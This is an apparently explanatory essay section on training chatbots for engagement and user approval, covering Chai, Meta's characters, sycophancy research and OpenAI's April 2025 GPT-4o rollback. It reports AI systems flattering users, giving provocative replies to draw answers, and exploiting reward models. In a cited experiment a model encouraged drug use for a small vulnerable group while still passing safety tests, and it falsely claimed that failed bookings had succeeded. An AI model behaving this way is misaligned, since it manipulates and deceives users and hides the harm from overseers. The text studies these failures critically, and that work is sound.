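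YouTube had a similar experience when it stopped ranking by clicks. In both cases, the measure that was quickest to collect was a poor guide to whether people would return. The most likely explanation at Chai is that users remember bad replies, and the star ratings support this. A reward model that selected replies likely to get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, while one that selected for four stars had no clear effect. But all three filters in the thirty-day test reduced the retry rate by about the same amount, so fewer rejected replies can't be the whole explanation.

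According to the paper's abstract, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, and this "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. The retention figure comes from the combined filter in the table, which lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The largest increase in conversation length in the paper's text and tables is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from replacing the chatbot with Pygmalion, a differently trained version of GPT-J. The paper is also unfinished, with "X%" where the gain from K = 2 should be.

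All of these results come from Chai itself. The company released its models and training data, but outsiders can't repeat an A/B test on its users. The baseline was also weak. Without the filter, the app showed GPT-J's first reply, and small models of that period wrote many poor replies that a filter could easily improve on. The percentages are relative, so a 30% increase could mean that retention rose from 10% to 13%. Irvine and colleagues do not give the starting rate.

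Chai's next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used a stronger baseline, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It tested a mixture of three chatbots with 6 to 13 billion parameters, with one chosen at random to write each reply. Over thirty days, new users who got this mixture spent more time on the app and returned more often than those who got the much larger GPT-3.5. The comparison was not quite even, since the small models had Chai's extra training and its reward filter, and the paper mentions neither for GPT-3.5.

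Irvine and colleagues had treated retention as the overall goal. Lu and colleagues call retention useful but imperfectly aligned with what truly matters to them, and instead make the time each visiting user spends on the app their main objective. They assume that good conversations keep people longer, although Chai's thirty-day test had shown that conversation length and the rate at which users return can diverge widely.

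### Which replies make people answer

Chai's researchers measured how long people stayed but did not examine how the filter changed the replies. Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University examined this for a similar filter in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). Using 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had put online, they trained a classifier to predict whether the user would write back. For each message, they drew twenty candidate replies and kept the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers then compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 checked both sets for traits such as hostility.

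The crowdworkers did not prefer the chosen replies. Controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5% and off-topic ones from 11.5% to 16%. Requests for information, such as "tell me about the dune", rose from 32.5% to 47.5%. Pang and colleagues suspect that many of these replies provoked people into answering again. An angry answer counts as much as a grateful one under this label, as it does under Facebook's points for comments.

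These percentages probably come from small samples, since they all fall in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 replies per version. If so, unfriendly replies rose from 18 to 25, which could be chance, and controversial ones from 34 to 49, which is less likely to be. The team tested the replies on paid judges rather than on people who were free to leave, so nobody knows whether the hostile ones would have kept a conversation going.

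Pang and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they chose replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words. Controversial replies fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%, and the crowdworkers preferred the result. Replies that GPT-3.5 classified as insincere rose from 20% to 22.5%. Both filters learned from what users did next in the same conversations, so the harm came from the particular behaviour the first filter rewarded.

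### Meta's characters

Meta lets people create chatbot characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the model behind these characters through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

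Each version went through the same cycle. The team collected conversations with the current model, removed unsafe or identifying material, and drew a varied sample in which no character supplied more than 3% of the conversations. Trained annotators then compared two replies to the same message and chose the more engaging one. From these choices the team built a *preference model*, a reward model that gives every reply a score r. The scores translate into a probability:

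P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, there should be a 73% chance that the annotator prefers A. This score was the main reward in reinforcement learning. It was only a rough guide to the annotators' preferences, because the last preference model with results in the paper agreed with them on 75% of comparisons from finished conversations and 65% of those from live ones. Guessing would achieve 50%.

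The team also trained classifiers on user behavior to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart, or send written feedback. Nie and colleagues kept only the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up, and used them only to choose training examples. A model wrote several replies to a real user's message, the reward models ranked them, and a top reply with a high enough score became an example for the next version to imitate. This is best-of-N selection during training, as in Han and colleagues' experiment.

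User behaviour had its greatest influence at the release gate. Meta tried each new version on about 10% of users for seven days, compared them with another 10% on the current version, and looked at two measures:

breadth = average over all users of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total activity of all users ÷ number of users with any activity

Nie and colleagues don't say exactly what makes a user active, but their appendix gives the number of messages sent as an example of total activity. Suppose that in a group of four, one person uses the characters on all seven days and sends 70 messages, another uses them on two days and sends 10, and the other two don't use them. Breadth is (7/7 + 2/7 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.32, and depth is (70 + 10) / 2 = 40. If a third person then tries a character on one day and sends 4 messages, breadth rises to 0.36 but depth falls to 28, so a company that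 tracked only depth would see the new user as a decline in engagement.

Breadth is the share of the group that uses the characters on an average day, so it is a version of daily active users (DAU). Depth is engagement among the people who use the characters at all. A seven-day test can't show whether anyone comes back after a month.

The paper gives these changes for the eight versions after the launch, with 95% margins of error, which are rounded here:

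| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.5 |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.6 |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.45 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 4.0 |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Seven versions improved each measure, but only six improved both, and only four improved both by more than the margins of error. The largest gains in breadth and depth came from different versions.

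If the eight results multiplied, breadth would have grown by about 21% and depth by about 74%. But a one-week gain may not last, as Facebook found with its extra notifications. Some of the gains also came from pictures rather than from the way the characters wrote. V9 introduced pictures on request, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%, the version's entire gain. In V10 the characters began sending pictures without being asked, and the team calls this the main reason for that version's improvement.

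Some of the progress would have pleased users whatever Meta's target was. Between V2 and V8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. People may have talked longer partly because the characters stayed in role more often.

### Why Meta did not reward user signals directly

In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up largely agreed with the preference model on which versions were better, and would have been much cheaper than annotators. Han and colleagues, at the same company, had used the predicted chance of a heart directly as a reward. Nie and colleagues nevertheless found four biases and concluded that such classifiers were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, because a model could raise its scores without writing better replies.

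Thumbs-up ratings can miss the value of a reply that only helps later in the conversation. Someone who asks for help with a holiday may get a question about the budget first and an itinerary afterwards. Users rarely give the question a thumbs-up, even when the itinerary depends on it, so a model trained on these ratings learns to skip the question and write a long answer straight away.

Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes. The classifier learns to associate flattery with approval, and a chatbot trained on it starts to flatter earlier. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT in 2025. The classifier that predicts whether users will keep talking has the opposite fault. It counts a friendly "have a good night" as a failure because the user then goes to bed, so training a model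 on this signal would reward it for putting off the goodbye.

Another bias arises because people use characters for different things, and the ratio of positive to negative labels varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures. If users gave a thumbs-up to 6% of romantic replies and 1% of pictures, for example, a classifier could predict ratings fairly well by detecting romance, without measuring the quality of the reply. During training, a reply might then score higher merely because it sounds more romantic than the alternatives.

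The last problem is that the mood of a conversation carries over from one message to the next. A user who has enjoyed ten messages will probably answer the eleventh even if it is dull. The classifiers relied too heavily on signs of mood from earlier turns and too little on the reply they were supposed to score.

Earlier turns can also affect the chatbot directly, so a bias can grow even after a company removes it from the reward. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so they could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of the conversations it was continuing.

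The failure of V12, in November 2024, was the other reason for caution. Before each release, Meta calculated a *win rate*, the share of cases in which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. On messages from real users, V12 won 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version. On messages from internal testers, it won only 43.7% of the time, which means it had become worse. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies the reward model overrated.

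They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and write that the later versions stayed below it. Their own figures contradict this, since V14, one of the most successful versions, had a win rate of 68.1% on users' messages. V11 also did very well at 66.5%. V12 differed from both mainly in its poor result with internal testers, so a gap between testers' and users' win rates looks like a better warning, though this is a guess based on a single failure.

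V12 is also weaker evidence against user signals than the four biases are. The paper cites it as a reason not to reward those signals directly, but doesn't report how much weight they had in that version. The same failure can occur with a reward based on paid annotators.

The decision removed user signals from only one stage. Meta still selected its characters' training examples partly by predicting whether a user would continue the conversation, and Pang and colleagues had found that a similar signal favoured controversial replies. Nie and colleagues tracked emojis, preachy language, needless refusals and positive sentiment, but reported no measure of hostility or flattery. They count the rise in positive sentiment, from 47% of replies in V1 to 63% in V8, as an improvement. It may be one, but more flattery would also raise that figure.

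### Users' welfare

Neither Irvine and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues measured whether people who talked more were better off. They did not ask users whether they felt less lonely, slept enough, saw more or less of their friends, or later thought the time well spent. Chai's star ratings come closest, but users rate single replies during a conversation, and could rate them highly yet later regret the time they spent. Meta's team screened the characters for unsafe content and writes that conversations with them centre on entertainment, social connection and well-being, but it did not measure well-being.

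Averages also hide the people for whom the question matters most. Chai left conversations of more than 100 messages out of its main measure. Meta included heavy users but published only the mean. If 100 people each send 50 messages a week, a 19.4% rise in depth means 970 more messages in total. Everyone could have sent about ten more, or ten people could have sent 97 more each and the other ninety no more than before.

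## User approval as a training signal, and the dispute over whether it causes sycophancy

Meta kept predicted thumbs-up ratings out of the reward used to train its characters, partly because the classifier had learned to associate flattery with approval. Instead, the company mainly rewarded responses that paid annotators preferred. But annotators may like flattery too, and many researchers attribute chatbots' sycophancy to annotators' ratings. Two papers from autumn 2026 challenge that explanation.

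### How a small leaning among raters can grow

Engineers often train a reward model, as Meta did for its characters, on the choices of raters who compare two replies to the same prompt. Meta used the standard formula for turning scores into choices, known as *Bradley–Terry*. If reply A scores d points more than reply B, the formula predicts that a rater prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d).

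Suppose a user writes that people use only 10% of their brains. Reply A agrees, and reply B corrects the mistake. If A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) = 0.55, so 55% of raters should prefer A. Training runs this calculation backwards. If 55% of raters chose A, the reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2 between the replies.

Reinforcement learning can turn this small gap into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They start from the usual training objective, in which β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. The model that does best on it is

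π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reply's score, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.2/β). Suppose the original model agrees with the mistake in 20% of its replies, and every agreeing reply scores 0.2 more than every correction:

| Weight of the penalty, β | Agreeing replies after training |
|---|---|
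| 1 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 65% |

If the original model repeated the mistake in 0.1% of replies, training with β = 0.1 would raise the share to only 0.7%, because there would be little agreement to amplify.

Replies of the same kind usually get different scores, so training can make agreement less common even when agreeing replies score higher on average. In a hypothetical case, every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections are curt and score 0, and the tenth is an excellent explanation that scores 3. Corrections average 0.3. Light training (β = 2) raises the share of agreeing replies from 20% to 23%, but heavier training (β = 0.5) cuts it to 4% because the model increasingly writes the excellent explanation.

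Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N rose, best-of-N selection with the same reward model made replies more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others.

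### Paid raters and users

A paid rater typically compares two replies to a question somebody else wrote. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is rating a single reply to their own message, and most users don't click at all. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding, and it answers that she is probably hurt and that he should call her. A paid rater, who has no stake in the matter, may find this sensible, but the man may click thumbs-down.

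Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that reward models are more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own prompts. Some raters will share a user's misconception and prefer the reply that repeats it, and the person who wrote the prompt is most likely to share it.

A chatbot can also infer from a message that a user is lonely or easily persuaded, but it usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply. Training on paid ratings can therefore teach it only tricks that work on raters in general. This difference is less clear when companies pay people to chat with a model and rate its replies as they go, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, did for its public dataset hh-rlhf.

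*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Claude users gave to their own conversations. Users tended to favour conversations with "disempowerment potential", which roughly means a risk of weakening a person's judgement or control over their decisions. The paper warns that training on such ratings could create bad incentives. But these are correlations among people who chose to rate, and the ratings don't show whether anyone later regretted the conversation.

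### Sycophancy in Anthropic's preference data

The best-known evidence against paid ratings comes from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2.

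The developers of all five assistants had used human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause there. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the reply matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts which reply the rater chose:

P(rater prefers A) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

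Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature matters to raters. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Its effect is therefore similar in size to the 55% leaning in the example above. Raters also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

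Sharma and colleagues then studied what happened when Anthropic optimized against the preference model for Claude 2, which it had trained on a mix of human and AI judgements. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly praised texts that the user liked and more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same preference model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated such mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

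In another experiment, users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not necessarily hold the misconception, so people who did might have been worse judges. But the sycophantic replies were also unusually convincing, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 drafts.

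The last test used a model that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic. For each of the hardest misconceptions, the model wrote 4,096 replies and the preference model chose one. The chosen reply was still sycophantic for about 75% of these misconceptions. A judge that always preferred truthful replies would have reduced this to about 25%. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the preference model chose a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available.

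### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used KTO, a method that needs only single replies marked good or bad. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers updated the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the average rating stopped rising.

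The conversations were of four kinds. In the first, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and gave the chatbot good ratings if it encouraged them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. In the third, users were unsure whether to do something harmful. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

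Harmful behaviour appeared in all four within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and theft, and agreed with extreme political views. After a failed booking, it claimed it had succeeded or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. Larger Gemma 2 models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then changed the first setting so that most users rewarded good advice and a small group still rewarded encouragement. Even when this group was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest ratings because each group got the replies it liked.

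Targeting on this scale is hard to detect. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings but led it to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to spot.

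Experiments with simulated users are enough to show that a model trained with a common method can learn to manipulate users and to target a small group of them, but not how many real people would reward this, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users liked. Williams and colleagues concede that the third setting is unrealistic, since users who followed harmful advice went on to have a good experience. They defend the overall result by arguing that it requires only a small minority of real users to give such ratings, which is plausible.

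The conditions also favoured manipulation in other ways. Every conversation in the first setting concerned harmful behaviour, while only a small fraction do in ordinary use. Real users rate few replies, and companies combine their ratings with rewards for accuracy and safety. The models received descriptions of how gullible the vulnerable users were, although they also targeted these users without this explicit cue. Williams and colleagues did not test the models on real users, because repeatedly releasing such models would be expensive and ethically difficult.

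### The training stage at which sycophancy appears

If human approval causes sycophancy, models should become more sycophantic when developers train them on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers published a copy after each training stage. *Pre-training* teaches a model to continue general text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it to imitate example replies, and *preference training* makes chosen replies more likely relative to rejected ones. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also have a final stage that rewards answers that pass a software check.

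Yang and colleagues used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often it sides with a user's opinion, with 50% as neutral, and ELEPHANT measures how often it spares the feelings of people who ask for advice. The table gives sycophancy scores in percent:

| Test | Model | Pre-training | SFT | Preference training | Final |
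|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
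| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning raised the ELEPHANT scores by 27 to 35 points, while preference training changed them by at most 4. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez test, came after preference training.

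These figures are good evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in these three models. They are weaker evidence about human approval, because much of the preference data did not come from people. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that for most of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers labelled the reply of a strong model, Qwen3-32B, as chosen and the reply of a much weaker model as rejected. For Tülu 3, a GPT model judged the pairs.

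Human preferences may also have entered through the SFT data, since much of it came from larger models that had already been trained on human preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for sycophancy. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. On average, SFT and preference data produced it about equally, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. Preference training works on the difference between two replies, however, so this comparison of volumes is weaker evidence than it appears. In all three models' data, the chosen replies produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. The measure may also partly reflect a cheerful tone, since the highest-scoring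 datasets contained many words like "glad" and "fun".

Another study of OLMo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), reports that sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training and stayed at that level, whereas Yang and colleagues found an increase of only 3.3 points on SycEval at the same stage. The tests differ. SycEval uses four increasingly forceful rebuttals, while the test in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* counts how often a model gives way to a challenge such as "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) had already identified five ways of measuring sycophancy, which are hard to compare, and found no study that measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic.

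The increase in OLMo 3's sycophancy probably did not come from human approval either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* repeats the training on parts of the data. Training only on pairs of replies from a strong and a weak model raised sycophancy more than the full dataset did, while training only on the pairs judged by GPT had less than half the effect. The larger the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected replies, the more sycophantic the new model became. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* looked for sycophancy in the text of the pairs but could not find it, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. Preference training can therefore pass sycophancy from one model to another even if nobody rewards it.

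### Justified agreement and personal context

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore separated valid claims from invalid, contested and unverifiable ones. They examined three sets of human ratings: hh-rlhf, votes from users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which comes from annotators in five countries. The table shows how the preferred reply compared with the alternative:

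| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap is the "more" column minus the "less" column, in percentage points, calculated before rounding. Some of the gap reflects justified agreement. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in the first two datasets and 4 in the third. But for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

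The Chatbot Arena result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own prompts. It doesn't confirm the conjecture, because the prompts and models also differ between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human ratings contain only a weak and uneven preference for agreement. However, they did not train a model on those ratings, and the calculation at the start of this section shows that a weak preference can have a large effect.

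The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge followed written criteria for values such as supportiveness, some of which explicitly rewarded agreement. The researchers chose 20 values because they were likely to favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

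Personal information had the largest effect on sycophancy at the time of use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a message that invited sycophancy, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A profile that matched the user increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The users and profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in real products.

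Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found that models also criticise people less when replying to them directly. They gave seven models real Reddit posts about personal conflicts, once as a stranger's story to evaluate and once as a message from the user. Between 28% and 46% of the critical judgements disappeared when the model replied to the user. Telling the models that the user was, for example, sad or lonely made most of them withhold criticism even more often. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this added 17 to 25 percentage points on the same posts.

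Personal context and training can jointly explain sycophancy. A model can infer from a profile what the user would like to hear, but whether it acts on that information depends on how its developers trained it. The 7-point effect can't be ranked against the gaps in the rating data, because the effect is a change in the model's replies and the gaps concern raters' choices.

### What approval contributes

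The best-supported finding is that training on approval does not remove sycophancy. Anthropic's preference model ranked other replies above available truthful ones, and Claude 2 was sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning and remained so afterward. Yang and colleagues' three models also remained sycophantic after preference training, although two became less so on SycEval.

Training on approval can strengthen sycophancy, but it doesn't always. Whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the question, the other features that raters reward, and how hard the developer optimizes. This explains how Sharma and colleagues could see one kind of sycophancy rise and another fall with the same preference model.

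Little evidence supports the claim that user approval creates sycophancy from nothing. Models show sycophancy before preference training, and some of it may come from imitating other models. Williams and colleagues produced manipulation that their original model almost never showed, but only with simulated users who rewarded manipulation. None of these studies trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users and then measured its sycophancy. OpenAI added such ratings to the reward in its April 2025 update, but that was a product release, not a controlled experiment.

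## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year, mostly to make it more helpful and change its personality. It withdrew the April 2025 update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two explanations and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

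### How OpenAI chose the version called HH

An update to GPT-4o began as many small changes to the training process. Engineers tested these separately, combined them in one model and then evaluated the result. For the April update, they built many versions with slightly different training recipes, according to the New York Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI then gave the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. The winner was a version employees called HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

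Return rates had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Nick Turley, who led the team, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023. The hire was controversial because OpenAI had until then judged its work by how impressive its demonstrations were, and some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

Before 2025, OpenAI had also used users' preferences to choose and train versions of GPT-4o. According to its *Model Release Notes*, users "tend to prefer" the version it released in August 2024, but the company could not yet say exactly how the replies differed. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own questions and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. Mint reprinted the Journal's February 2026 report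 as *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*.

Before a release, experienced staff also talk to the new model and judge how it feels, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran this check on HH. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it praised users in exaggerated language.

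OpenAI gave a milder account in its longer explanation, published on 2 May 2025. It said that some testers had found the model slightly off and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem internally but never recorded it as an objection. The difference affects how one judges the decision, since a specific warning is harder to overrule than vague unease.

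OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI had to weigh good test scores and positive user feedback against the impressions of a few of its staff. OpenAI writes that it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users" and that this was the wrong call.

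### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out HH between 24 and 25 April. In the release notes, OpenAI promised better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a more proactive style. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". The technology news site The Decoder reported that he also admitted it "glazes too much", slang for flattery.

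Users on X and Reddit soon began baiting the model into ridiculous answers. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realized.

On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (quoted in Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. A company can change these instructions within hours because it doesn't have to change the model's parameters.

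The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new system prompts. The old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as the conversation went on. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that the system prompt used at launch had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found a fix.

OpenAI said the new instructions reduced much of the problem, but on Monday 28 April it began replacing HH with an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman announced that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it later that day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) records. OpenAI published its shorter explanation the same day.

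### The version that OpenAI restored

Employees called the restored version GG. OpenAI had released it in late March and now described its behaviour as more balanced than HH's. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic two days earlier. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved performance in mathematics, science and coding. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

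If OpenAI first rewarded the model for thumbs-up clicks in HH, that reward cannot have caused the sycophancy in GG. This makes it harder to attribute all of the sycophancy to those clicks.

The earlier training on users' choices between two answers is a possible cause of the sycophancy, because those users were judging replies to their own questions. In a post quoted in Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Shapira and colleagues later made a similar conjecture. Nobody has published a test of this idea on GPT-4o.

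OpenAI's two posts also leave some doubt about how new the thumbs signal was. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how the company normally teaches its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took the longer post to mean that OpenAI had not rewarded a model for these clicks before. Willison read it the same way and was surprised, because the company had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. The posts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the clicks differently, such as to select training examples, as Meta did for its characters.

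HH was public for only a few days, but the restored GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model that summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot show how much any one version contributed, because people in crisis may also turn to chatbots more often, and at least one of the most serious cases began before HH existed. They are still a reason not to assume that the rollback solved the problem.

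### How a thumbs signal can weaken another reward

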